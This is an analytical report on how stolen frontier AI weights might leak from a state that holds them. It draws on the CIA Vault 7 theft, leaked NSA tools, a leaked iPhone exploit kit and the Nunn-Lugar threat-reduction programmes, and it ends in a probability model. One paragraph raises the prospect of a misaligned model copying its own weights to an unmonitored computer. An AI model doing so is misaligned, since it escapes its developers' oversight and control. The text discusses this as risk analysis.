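WikiLeaks began publishing the material, which it called Vault 7, on 7 March 2017. The CIA discovered the theft from that announcement, ten and a half months after it happened. The agency finished its own review that October, and part of it became public when US senator Ron Wyden (2020) attached an excerpt to a letter to the director of national intelligence. The reviewers called day-to-day security "woefully lax". The centre's network met all the agency's requirements at the time, but staff shared administrator passwords, nothing effectively stopped them from using removable drives, and they could access old data indefinitely. The centre had also failed to prepare for the exposure of its tools.

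Nobody had monitored what users did on that network, so the reviewers could only estimate that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. They added that if he had stolen it for a hostile state that kept it secret, "we might still be unaware of the loss". This is the most direct official evidence that a government can lose digital weapons without noticing.

The CIA's reviewers judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools, which was better protected and took up several terabytes. Prosecutors later said the theft covered the "entire" development archives, but they did not mention this folder in their summary. If the CIA was right, the size of the files helped protect them, which gives some support to Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave its network.

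Prosecutors said Schulte wanted revenge on the CIA, so he did not need a buyer. The Justice Department said the leak cost the agency hundreds of millions of dollars. On 1 February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the leak and for possessing images of child sexual abuse. Most of the sentence was for the leak, according to Fortune (2024). *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, calls the sentence the longest yet for disclosing defence secrets outside traditional spying.

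No attack on the scale of WannaCry followed the CIA leak. By the time of the CIA's review, WikiLeaks had released mostly manuals and only limited source code, so hackers would have needed to do more work than they did with the NSA's tools. In January 2023, researchers at the Chinese company Qihoo 360 reported malicious software based on a CIA tool whose code WikiLeaks had published in November 2017. They had first detected it in October 2022 and could not identify who was using it.

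### An iPhone kit that changed hands in 2025

The most recent suspected leak involves a kit for breaking into iPhones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the kit through three groups of users. In February 2025 a customer of a surveillance company was using it against carefully chosen targets. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used it on visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites, where it stole cryptocurrency. Researchers told CyberScoop that this was the first mass attack on iPhones.

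Google did not say who built the kit and could not tell how it had spread, but suspected a second-hand market. The security company iVerify concluded in *Coruna Exploit* (2026) that the United States had built it and that somebody had later leaked or stolen it. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) cites two former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris, who told TechCrunch that the company's hacking unit had developed at least part of it. Both are anonymous, so the American origin is likely but not proven. The leak may also have come from the contractor rather than a government, since a former executive of the same unit went to prison in February 2026 for selling eight hacking tools to a Russian broker.

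### Four measures for comparison

| Measure | NSA tools | CIA tools | Coruna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to discovery | Unknown, perhaps three years | 10.5 months | Unknown |
| Publication to harmful reuse | 28 days at most | About five years, in the first known case | Never published before criminals used it |
| Who reused the tools | North Korea, Russia, criminals; Chinese groups had versions earlier | Unidentified | Suspected Russian spies, then criminals in China |
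| Whether patching cancelled their value | Largely, but slowly | Unclear | Only on updated phones |

The discovery times in the table probably make agencies look more alert than they are, because a theft by someone who kept quiet would not appear there. The CIA found out about its loss because WikiLeaks wanted publicity, and the NSA learned how much it had lost because the Shadow Brokers also wanted publicity.

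People seem to have reused the tools more quickly when less work was left to do. The NSA's tools were ready to use, and the International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* links to a report that criminals had used them to mine cryptocurrency before WannaCry. A complete copy of a model's weights would resemble the NSA's finished tools more than the CIA's manuals, although the user would need suitable hardware.

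The governments blamed for the two best-known attacks already had capable hacking services. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of weaker groups using leaked tools, but the pattern may partly reflect which attacks governments investigate. A small criminal gang that used a leaked tool would attract much less attention than a state that shut down hospitals. Groups that want to kill many people also had little reason to use these tools, which are better suited to spying and extortion. The lack of recorded attacks by such groups is therefore poor evidence that they would ignore a leaked AI model.

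Patching worked best for people who did it promptly. WannaCry came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and NotPetya came 105 days after it. Coruna worked only on iPhone software released before January 2024, yet criminals were still using it on a large scale nearly two years later. Microsoft's fix also depended on the NSA's willingness to give up its own tool, and the agency told Microsoft about the flaw only after the Shadow Brokers had made keeping it secret much less useful. Even a remedy as slow as patching would be unavailable for stolen weights.

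## What Nunn-Lugar and similar programmes did and achieved

The largest attempt to stop state weapons from leaking began in November 1991, when the US Congress agreed to pay for securing and destroying Soviet weapons. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had proposed this after the August coup, and the resulting Cooperative Threat Reduction programme is still called Nunn-Lugar. It helped eliminate thousands of missiles and their launchers, but it is much harder to say how many thefts it prevented.

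### The bargain in the 1991 law

The *CFE Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), a U.S. law mainly about a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, provided the money by letting the president take up to $400 million from existing defence funds to destroy, move, store and safeguard Soviet weapons. A larger proposal, which included humanitarian aid, had failed a few weeks earlier because many members of Congress did not want to be seen sending money to Moscow during an American recession.

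The law's sponsors tried to meet that objection. The work was to use American technology and technicians where feasible, so American companies would receive much of the money. The president could ask for repayment in oil or minerals. Before any country received help, he had to certify that it was committed to spending heavily from its own funds on dismantlement, forgoing excessive military modernisation, keeping the recovered nuclear material out of new weapons, letting Americans verify the destruction, obeying arms control agreements and respecting human rights.

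A president can more easily certify that a country is committed to meeting a condition than that it has met it. When even certifying commitment became difficult, Congress allowed waivers. The Congressional Research Service (2009) lists these waivers among the issues that analysts debated. Belarus lost its aid in 1997 because of the human rights condition.

Spending began slowly. In July 1992, Congress's auditors reported that there was enough money but that most of the $400 million was not yet tied to specific projects (GAO, *Russian Nuclear Weapons*, 1992). Congress nevertheless raised the ceiling to $800 million over two years. A decade later, it was providing $300 million to $400 million a year (Woolf, *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*, 2002).

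The table gives the main official totals. Most come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013). The costs in the last three rows are rough estimates.

| Tool | Official count | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying missiles, bombers and submarines | 2,531 missiles, 1,187 launchers, 155 bombers, 33 submarines | $2.4 billion |
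| Moving warheads by rail | 616 train shipments | $410 million |
| Securing warhead stores | 24 Defense Department upgrades, plus 39 naval and 25 missile-force sites | $1.9 billion |
| Building a store at Mayak | Room for material from 25,000 warheads | $480 million |
| Guarding and counting nuclear material | Sites holding well over half of about 600 tonnes | $6.4 billion, including some warhead work |
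| Buying diluted uranium | 500 tonnes of HEU | $17 billion, mostly from sales of reactor fuel |
| Project Sapphire | About 600 kg of HEU | $20–30 million |
| Paying scientists | More than 22,000 former weapons scientists | Over $1 billion, shared with other donors |

### Missiles, warheads and the three republics

The programme also helped deactivate 7,616 warheads, meaning that they left active deployment. Russia dismantled warheads in its own plants, without American officials watching. The scorecard lists deactivation as 82 percent complete against a target for 2018, but the figure is 57 percent against the scorecard's starting total of 13,300 warheads in about 1994. The missile total also needs care, because more than a third of those missiles were carried by aircraft.

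Russia had promised to eliminate many of these weapons under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), so much of the reduction would probably have happened anyway. American cutting equipment and contractors helped Russia do it sooner, and perhaps more thoroughly.

Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus are a better test of the programme. Ukraine inherited roughly 1,900 strategic warheads, Kazakhstan 1,400 and Belarus 81. In 1992 all three agreed to become states without nuclear weapons, but Ukraine held out for better terms. In January 1994 it signed a statement with Russia and the United States. Under it, Russia would compensate Ukraine with reactor fuel, and the United States would advance Russia $60 million to start the deliveries. Ukraine also expected more Nunn-Lugar aid. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus that November.

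The Congressional Research Service concludes that the promise of aid helped win these agreements. That is probably the programme's most valuable result, although Ukraine had other reasons to give up its warheads, since it lacked the codes to arm them and the industry to maintain them. In return, Ukraine also received a promise from Russia, Britain and the United States in December 1994 to respect its borders, which Russia broke in 2014 by annexing Crimea.

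Moving warheads exposes them to theft, so the United States bought armoured blankets, containers and safer railway cars. It later paid for about 48 trainloads a year, each carrying 20 to 30 warheads, for a total of 1,000 to 1,500 a year. We can't tell from the number of trainloads how many warheads became safer, because the same warhead might travel twice, first to a store and later to a dismantlement plant.

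### Guards, locks and inventories

The US Department of Energy first improved security at Russian nuclear sites with quick measures such as stronger doors, new locks and fences. Later it added alarms, monitoring equipment and electronic access controls, and moved material into fewer buildings. Several of these measures would have made Leonid Smirnov's theft at Luch harder. Luch was later one of the sites where Russia used American money to dilute surplus HEU.

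Congress provided $6.4 billion for this work between the 1993 and 2014 budgets, or about $290 million a year. Around 2013, the Department of Energy was spending roughly six times that each year on its own security, according to Bunn.

Secrecy delayed the work at warhead storage sites. For several years Russia would not tell the Americans exactly how many sites needed help or let them in to design the upgrades. The two governments agreed on limited access in February 2003, and two years later Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin promised to speed up the work. The main upgrades were finished by 2009, about 17 years after the Soviet breakup.

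The storage facility at Mayak, in the Urals, also came late. It took in its first material in July 2006, long after the worst years of unpaid guards and runaway inflation. The United States had helped design and build it for plutonium and uranium from dismantled warheads, and supplied more than 26,000 containers.

### Buying and removing uranium

In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian warheads over 20 years, after Russia had diluted it into fuel for power stations. Russian plants mixed each kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent with about 28 kilograms enriched to 1.5 percent. The mixture contained (0.90 + 28 × 0.015) / 29, or about 4.6 percent uranium-235, which is too little for a bomb without further enrichment.

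Officials equated the 500 tonnes of uranium with 20,000 warheads. At the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb that international inspectors use, it was enough for about 18,000. The last shipment left in 2013. For much of the time that shipments were running, fuel made from the uranium supplied around a tenth of American electricity.

The purchase worked well partly because both sides profited. Russia's nuclear industry earned about $17 billion when it badly needed money, and American power companies got fuel they would have had to buy anyway. The purchase also gave the uranium a legal buyer. But Russia chose which uranium to sell and kept several hundred tonnes, so the purchase did little about the small, badly guarded stocks at research institutes that thieves could most easily reach.

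Project Sapphire removed a stock of this more exposed kind. The Ulba plant at Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, had about 600 kilograms of HEU left over from a Soviet project to make submarine fuel. By the inspectors' measure, that was enough for about 21 bombs. The journalist David Hoffman writes that a padlock secured the door of the store. Kazakhstan told the Americans about the uranium, and in early 1994 an American engineer visited and confirmed what it was. That October a team of 31 arrived in secret and spent about six weeks repacking the uranium. In November three military transport aircraft flew it to the United States.

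The project had an unusually clear effect because it removed all the uranium from the store, though we don't know whether anyone would otherwise have stolen it. American and Russian teams later removed HEU from research reactors in many other countries. In 2002, a private foundation paid $5 million that one such project in Serbia needed but the US government could not legally provide.

### The science centres

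The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to keep weapons experts from moving abroad. It opened in 1994, and a sister centre opened in Kyiv the following year. Teams of scientists proposed civilian projects, and the centres paid the scientists directly, which kept the money away from tax officials and institute directors. The Moscow centre eventually approved more than $800 million in projects.

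The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022) says American programmes provided civilian work for more than 22,000 former weapons scientists. The Moscow centre's own count of the people it helped was over 70,000, presumably because it included everyone who worked on a project.

The National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996), part of an early review of the Moscow centre, estimated that Russia had a core of 10,000 to 20,000 weapons researchers and another 40,000 to 50,000 people with knowledge that might interest a hostile state. These estimates came from the centre through its executive director, Glenn Schweitzer, so they don't independently support the figure of 60,000 he published later.

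The council's emigration figures suggest that few scientists were leaving even before the centre opened. Just over 2,000 people a year emigrated from Russia's science sector between 1990 and 1993, including staff without degrees. Of the 35,000 people who emigrated from all sectors in the second half of 1992, seven had doctorates and 67 had the degree below. The council warned that these statistics were very limited, and they leave out scientists who went abroad on temporary contracts. Many more researchers took ordinary jobs in Russian business. The centre may have kept some people from leaving later, but it cannot explain why so few had left by 1993.

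### A natural experiment with $500 grants

The best evidence on whether grants keep scientists at their work comes from a private programme. In 1993 a foundation created by George Soros gave $500 each to scientists in the former Soviet Union who did basic research. That was about a year's salary, and the same sum that Smirnov had hoped to get for his uranium. To qualify, applicants had to have published three papers in approved journals since 1988 and earned little the year before.

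*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) compares scientists just above and just below the grant cutoff. Comparing everyone who got a grant with everyone who did not would be misleading, because productive scientists were more likely to qualify for one and more likely to succeed even without one. If two scientists had each published three papers, but one's earliest appeared in 1988 and the other's in 1987, the second had only two that counted. Scientists on either side of the cutoff were otherwise very similar in earlier output and length of career.

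Many eligible scientists never applied, and names were matched imperfectly, so scientists just above the eligibility line were only about 15 percentage points more likely to have received a grant than those just below it. They also published about 0.4 more papers each between 1994 and 1997. If the grants caused the whole difference, each grant led to about 0.4 / 0.15, or 2.7, extra papers. Ganguli's full statistical model gives a lower figure of 1.9 extra papers per grant, which is still enough to roughly double the average of 1.7 papers among scientists just below the line.

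The grants also kept people in science. About half of the scientists just below the cutoff for a grant were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, and a grant raised that share by about 40 percentage points. The effect came from scientists outside Moscow, where $500 bought more and there were fewer other jobs. The grants had no significant effect on emigration overall, but in Moscow they reduced it by 32 percentage points among scientists who kept publishing. A separate grant of $1,000 for the teams of leading scientists may have helped people emigrate by keeping their research careers going.

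In the published version, Ganguli (2017) counts more than 28,000 grants of $500 each. The total, about $14 million, was far less than the cost of any government programme of the time. But the estimates apply only to scientists near the cutoff, and most of them had never worked on weapons. Ganguli also measured careers through publications, which can't distinguish a scientist who joined a secret weapons programme abroad from one who left science to open a shop, because both would have stopped publishing.

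The study shows that a small payment can keep a scientist in research during an economic collapse. This is consistent with Ball and Gerber's survey, in which grant holders were less willing to work in countries such as Iran, but the study does not measure how many weapons experts stayed away from those countries.

### Counting thefts that did not happen

Nearly all the official totals count what the programme did, such as destroying silos, building fences and paying people. Its purpose was to reduce the number of weapons, materials and experts reaching people who should not have them. Nobody can measure how far it achieved this, because nobody knows how many thefts and sales would have happened without it.

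A low number of thefts is not enough to show that the programmes worked. A veteran of American nuclear security told Bunn that the only reason no American nuclear weapon had been stolen before 1973 was that nobody had tried to take one. The same could be true of many Russian sites, whether or not they received American-funded security upgrades.

The dates also weaken the case that the upgrades caused the fall in thefts after mid-1995. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reported in 2001 that American-funded systems protected only about 192 of Russia's 603 tonnes of weapons-usable nuclear material that was not in weapons. The upgrades at naval fuel stores were not finished until 2004. Most of the early decline therefore probably had other causes, such as slower inflation.

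Researchers would learn almost nothing by comparing sites that got upgrades early with those that had to wait. There were so few confirmed thefts at either kind of site after 1995 that even very effective upgrades would have made little measurable difference.

Auditors could check whether the equipment worked, which is better evidence than the amount spent but doesn't prove that any theft was prevented. GAO concluded in 2001 that the new systems were reducing the risk of theft. It also found a storage area open and unattended, and guards who ignored a metal detector when it went off.

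In its defence law for 2010, Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop better ways to measure how well Nunn-Lugar worked. A National Academies review in 2012 advised agencies to start by stating clear objectives and how these would make the United States safer. According to the Congressional Research Service, the review found this especially difficult for programmes that train people or build relationships. The State Department scores foreign export controls with a 419-point survey, which can show whether a country's rules have improved but not whether they have deterred smugglers.

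### Objections to the aid

Critics in Congress argued that every dollar of aid freed a dollar of Russian money for new weapons. Supporters replied that much of the aid arrived as American equipment and services, which Russia could not spend on missiles. But donated equipment also frees money if the government would otherwise have bought it. The aid therefore freed Russian money only where it funded work that Russia would have done anyway, which is also where the programme achieved least. The objection is strongest for missiles that Russia had to destroy under START, and weakest for locks at research institutes that could not pay their staff.

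Auditors found clearer problems with the payments to scientists. In 1999 GAO reported that only 37 percent of the money in a Department of Energy programme for weapons scientists had reached institutes in the former Soviet states. Most of the rest stayed with American laboratories. In 2007 GAO examined 97 projects in the department's programmes and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 people paid claimed no weapons experience. Some were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

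The department was not justified in counting all the technicians and support staff as former weapons scientists, though it could reasonably argue that research teams need support staff and that technicians have some of the tacit knowledge a foreign programme would want. Officials at several institutes also told the auditors that they no longer needed the money. The programme was designed for scientists who earned $100 a month, and by 2007 the Russian economy had recovered and fewer scientists were paid so little.

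Russia never opened its military biological sites. In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed on a process that began with visits to civilian sites, but they could not agree on visits to military ones, and the process ended in 1996 (NTI). Many of the officers who had run the Soviet programme later controlled Russia's biological defence work and the commission that was supposed to oversee disarmament.

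The Americans could still work with former Biopreparat institutes, and they helped dismantle an anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. This work was useful because underpaid civilian scientists were a real risk, but the Americans learned little from it about the part of the programme most likely to have continued.

Maintenance was a problem from the start, because an alarm system needs spare parts and people who take it seriously. After installing most of its equipment, the United States moved money into training and repairs. Russia took over the warhead stores in June 2013, and outsiders have had little means of checking them since. The US Department of Energy spent about $1.5 billion improving its own security in the late 1980s, but Bunn notes that within a few years its budgets were falling and its security managers were warning that they could not protect weapons and materials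 adequately. Since even a rich country let its own upgrades decay, it isn't safe to assume that another country has maintained upgrades that foreigners chose.

### Work outside the former Soviet Union

In its defence law for 2004, Congress first let the Pentagon spend Nunn-Lugar money outside the former Soviet Union, but only up to $50 million and only on short projects. The Pentagon first used this power to destroy a stock of chemical weapons in Albania. Congress removed the time limit on projects four years later. By 2013 the Pentagon was spending about as much outside the former Soviet Union as inside it.

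Other governments contributed too. In 2002 the G8, a group of large economies that then included Russia, promised up to $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States. The State Department later put the group's total funding at $21 billion.

The newer projects dealt less with destroying weapons and more with border controls, laboratory safety and disease surveillance, but visits to foreign sites could still reveal serious weaknesses. Bunn describes an American visit between 2005 and 2010 to a foreign site with enough highly enriched uranium to require the highest level of protection. The site had no perimeter fence, intrusion sensors or cameras. The country agreed to install them, but some of the work was still unfinished when congressional auditors visited in 2010 or 2011.

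These programmes need the consent of a functioning government, which is often missing when the danger is greatest. In Syria, the United States mainly helped neighbouring countries watch their borders until Assad agreed to give up his declared chemicals. Only then could it help destroy them. Another state can also seize the sites a programme has improved. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia seized two Ukrainian laboratories that the programme had upgraded in 2014 and has not let Ukraine back in.

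### Help for Pakistan

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States began a secret programme to help Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. The New York Times revealed it in November 2007 and put the cost at almost $100 million. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, fences, detection equipment and training in the United States.

Pakistan feared that the Americans wanted to find its weapons so that they could seize or destroy them in a crisis. It therefore kept Americans away from its most sensitive sites, and US officials could not fully check how it used the equipment. A former official told the newspaper that you could never be sure what had been accomplished. The programme's effect is even harder to judge than that of the upgrades in Russia, where Americans at least saw many of the buildings.

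The hardest question for the two governments concerned permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Some American nuclear experts wanted to share the technology because, they argued, everyone is safer if a stolen Pakistani weapon won't work. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said that if any country acquires nuclear weapons, the United States should help it lock them.

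Government lawyers objected that sharing it could violate American law and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping other states to make nuclear weapons. Designing a lock deep inside a weapon also means exchanging details of how the weapon works. There was a partial precedent in the 1970s, when American officials secretly helped France with its weapons, including their safety, partly by listening to French scientists describe their ideas and telling them whether they were on the right track.

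Pakistan also objected that an American lock might contain a hidden means of disabling the weapon. The Bush administration decided against sharing the lock technology, and Pakistan says it developed its own codes. No outsider has publicly confirmed how well they work. The episode suggests that a state will accept fences and goggles from a rival more readily than anything that touches the weapon.

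### Russia's withdrawal

The agreement that gave American contractors legal protection in Russia dated from 1992, when Russia could not pay for the work itself. In 2012 the United States proposed renewing it on mostly the same terms, but Russia refused that October.

By then Russia had more money, and its officials thought it unfair that Americans could visit Russian nuclear sites when Russians had no similar rights in the United States. Some American analysts agreed that Russia had reason to want a more equal arrangement. But Pentagon contracting rules required access to confirm that recipients were using the equipment properly, so American negotiators could make only limited concessions.

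The Nunn-Lugar agreement with Russia expired in June 2013. A narrower one let the Department of Energy keep working with Russia's civilian nuclear agency, but the Russian defence ministry dropped out, which ended joint work on missiles and warheads. In late 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, Russia also refused further American help securing its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. Congress was already moving to restrict the money. Russia was also leaving the Moscow science centre, which moved to Kazakhstan in 2015.

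The United States and Russia continued to remove HEU from other countries for a time. Inside Russia, losing contact may have mattered more than losing the money, which Russia could replace. American specialists had spent two decades visiting buildings and getting to know the people who ran them. Without those visits, Washington has to judge Russian nuclear security from intelligence and from thefts that become public.

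### Budget and scope in 2026

The Pentagon's programme is now much smaller. Its budget was $400 million in the first year, or more than $800 million in today's money, and $581.5 million in 2014. The *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book* from the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, lists $282.8 million for fiscal year 2026 and a request for $221.3 million for 2027, a cut of 22 percent.

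The programme still covers nuclear, chemical and biological threats, smuggling, and the transport and elimination of weapons. According to the budget document, the request is lower because of new defence priorities and because allies are taking on more of the burden.

The Department of Energy's work may shrink too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), the administration has proposed cutting funding and staff for nuclear nonproliferation at the NNSA, which runs this work. Members of Congress have discussed those cuts alongside the possibility that the NNSA might be asked to help monitor and verify Iran's nuclear capabilities.

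## How stolen AI weights could escape from the state that holds them

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier AI model. If one did, the most likely path to a leak would have five steps. The government steals the weights and copies them among its agencies, research institutes and favoured firms. Some event then weakens its control, and somebody removes a copy, which reaches a person or group with the hardware and skill to use it.

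### How one stolen copy becomes many

The closest precedent for stealing weights is A. Q. Khan's removal of centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor. Pakistan still had to make the centrifuges and enrich the uranium, whereas a state that stole weights might have the model running within days. RAND (2024) lists only two other things a thief would need, computing power and the model's architecture (the plan of how its learned numbers fit together). Engineers might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The thief would avoid the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

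The weights would probably spread beyond the agency that stole them. A hacking service may lack a large data centre and engineers who have run models of this size, while a commercial AI company has both. Code-breakers, weapons designers and the police would want the model too.

American officials worry about capabilities moving between Chinese companies and the Chinese state. Just Security describes a US interest in keeping what Chinese firms extract from American models out of military and intelligence systems. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) covers an allegation that distilled models already power military applications. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) covers a joint warning by three US agencies. All three sources are about distillation. They make it plausible that a stolen model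 would spread between Chinese firms and the army, but they are not evidence that anyone has stolen weights.

Older programmes lost track of materials and documents in the same way. A Soviet scientist reportedly carried a modified strain from a military institute to Biopreparat, and the papers of South Africa's Project Coast passed through a private company. The problem is worse for weights, which are much easier to duplicate than a culture or a roomful of paper.

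The risk of escape depends heavily on how many sites hold a copy. Suppose each site has a 1 percent chance a year of leaking its copy, independently of the others. With *n* sites, the chance that at least one copy gets out in a given year is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 1 percent for one site, about 10 percent for ten and about 40 percent for fifty.

Two AI models have leaked because many people had access to them. Meta launched LLaMA in February 2023 and let researchers apply for the weights. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms, according to *AI governance challenges part 3*, an article by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a model with performance close to GPT-4's had leaked, and its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. RAND counts at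 least one of these leaks, and arguably both, as the irreversible loss of one of the most capable models of its time.

Neither leak involved a state or any political turmoil. A state's copy would probably escape more slowly, because an official who leaked a state secret could spend decades in prison, while a researcher who broke Meta's terms risked little. The leaks are a better guide to what happens when a developer cannot supervise everyone who has the file.

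A government could avoid most of this copying by keeping the weights in one place and letting other agencies send questions to the model. RAND notes that most uses do not require full access to the weights. In this respect weights are easier to contain than expertise. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that an organisation can centralise weights on secured servers, while the know-how behind them leaks through conversations, documents and people's memories. But an agency that wanted to retrain the model, or run it on an isolated network, would need its own copy, and its chief might be powerful enough to get one.

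### What could set a copy loose

If the state collapsed, the uranium thefts after the Soviet breakup would be a reasonable guide to the neglect that followed, because computing centres would lose staff and supervision just as the fuel plants did. The thefts are a poor guide to timing, however, because weights would lose their value sooner than uranium. Leonid Smirnov could have kept his jar of uranium on the balcony for ten years without making it less useful to a bomb-maker, while a model on a forgotten drive would fall further behind newer models every month.

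A copy of the weights could also leak from a stable state. Joshua Schulte had access to the CIA's hacking tools and a grudge, which was enough for him to take them. He is probably the best precedent for an insider stealing weights, but his job was to build such tools, and a careful government could let far fewer people handle the weights. Defectors are a less reliable guide because most known defectors went to governments that wanted to expose a weapons programme, whereas a government that received a working model might prefer to use it quietly.

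Copying the weights would leave nothing missing, so the state might take as long to notice the leak as the CIA did. Even then, it would have an extra reason to keep quiet, because warning other countries would mean admitting that it had stolen the weights in the first place.

Nobody could recall a leaked copy. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. The same would be true of a leaked model.

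The model could not be patched either, but defenders could repair the systems it might attack. AISI describes the months before open-weight models catch up with closed ones as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. A leak would shorten that time. Even quick repairs leave openings, according to an October 2026 study in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings. In the study, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release.

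The model itself might also leak the weights. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee's short list of motives for theft, includes the possibility that a misaligned model would copy itself to a computer nobody monitors. No weapon offers a precedent for this. A state that stole the weights could face a greater risk of it than the developer, because the state would run the model without the developer's filters and perhaps with its safety training removed.

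### The hardware and skill to run it

The hardware needed to run stolen weights is easiest to estimate from large open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, and the chips must hold all of them in memory to run the model at a useful speed. That takes 15 chips with 192 gigabytes each, which fit in two standard eight-chip servers. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would let them fit on one server but would reduce the model's quality somewhat.

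Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars. Developers rarely publish the size of their closed models, so a stolen model might need more than one server. But a successful ransomware gang, or a group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo was, could afford two. Most individuals would have to rent the hardware.

Running the model would then be cheap. In one of AISI's tests, a model attacks a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long attempt, using 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes), cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

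North Korea apparently reused leaked NSA tools within 28 days of their publication. This is a useful precedent for how others might use leaked AI weights, but the NSA tools ran on ordinary computers, while the weights would need more powerful hardware. A gang with two servers could also run far fewer tasks at once than a government with a data centre, so the same weights would be less dangerous in the gang's hands.

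Skill is less of an obstacle for a group with stolen weights than it was for buyers of Soviet weapons expertise. Thousands of engineers now have practice running very large open-weight models, and the software is public. A stolen model with an unfamiliar architecture would take some extra work. The group would still need laboratory skill to make a pathogen with the model's help, though it could do nearly everything involved in hacking on a computer.

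### Use by a faction in a power struggle

A model that is good at hacking and surveillance would be much more useful than a nuclear weapon in a struggle for control of the government. The rebel generals in Algiers in 1961 could hardly have used the French nuclear device against Paris, and most factions that have fought over warheads would have had the same difficulty.

A security service that held the weights could use the model to read its rivals' messages, identify wavering officers, or disrupt communications on the day of a coup. In August 1991 the Soviet plotters could isolate Mikhail Gorbachev because they controlled his telephone lines. A faction with a capable model might do something similar without the telephone service's help, and could do so secretly for months before any open break.

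The warhead cases are also a poor guide to how such a struggle would end. Ukraine and Russia could not both have the same warhead, so their dispute ended when trains took the warheads to Russia. With a stolen model, two factions could each have a full copy, and the winner could not be sure it had found the loser's. The loser could take its copy into exile and trade it for money or protection. It might even publish the weights so that the winner would not be the only one to benefit from them.

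A government could still limit a faction's use of the model by cutting off power to its data centres, which are large, stay in one place and use a lot of electricity. Turkey's government did this in 2016 to Incirlik, a base it distrusted. Without that power, the faction couldn't run thousands of copies of the model at once, but it could still run a few on servers with a generator.

### Reasons to expect a thief to guard the weights

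A government may well protect a stolen model better than a company protects its own. The company has to serve millions of customers, whereas the government could keep the model on an isolated network and tell very few people about it. The government would also lose its advantage if the model spread.

Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish stolen weights, because revealing the theft would harm them diplomatically. The developer could probably recognise its model. For example, it could train the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on the suspected copy. He thinks a state could sell the weights to another state, perhaps for more than $100 million, but doubts they would be worth much if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind.

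This is a good reason to expect that a government would not deliberately release a stolen model, but it is weaker evidence that the government could prevent a leak. The NSA and the CIA had strong motives to protect their hacking tools, and both lost control of them. Secrecy can also weaken security, since officials who do not know about a programme cannot inspect it. F. W. de Klerk, for example, learned too late that he had been told little about Project Coast.

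The people involved may also have different interests from the state. Diplomatic embarrassment would deter a president, but it might appeal to an angry employee or a faction that had just lost. Guarding the weights closely can also slow work down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means limiting how many people and places have access to sensitive knowledge. They expect its strictest forms to change how an organisation works and to create tension between security and productivity. A government that stole a model to catch up with a rival might not accept the delay.

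### The yearly chance of harmful leakage

These steps form a chain of conditional probabilities. For one state with a strong hacking service, the chance of harmful leakage in a given year is

P = H × T × R × U × A

H is the chance that the state holds stolen frontier weights. T is the chance that, if it does, turmoil or a disaffected insider threatens its control that year. R is the chance that somebody then removes a copy. U is the chance that the copy reaches someone with the hardware, skill and intention to do serious harm, meaning harm on the scale of the WannaCry attack or worse. A is the chance that the model lets that person do more harm than the best open-weight model would.

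R, the chance that someone removes a copy of the weights, depends on whether they have spread within the state beyond the agency that stole them. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that they have spread, and that the chance of removal is 40 percent if they have and 10 percent if they have not. Then R is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 28 percent.

All the values in the table are illustrative assumptions. Multiplying the middle values gives 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.28 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.000336, or about 1 in 3,000 a year. The last column shows the result when one factor changes and the others stay at their middle values.

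| Factor | Middle value | Range | Yearly chance of harmful leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
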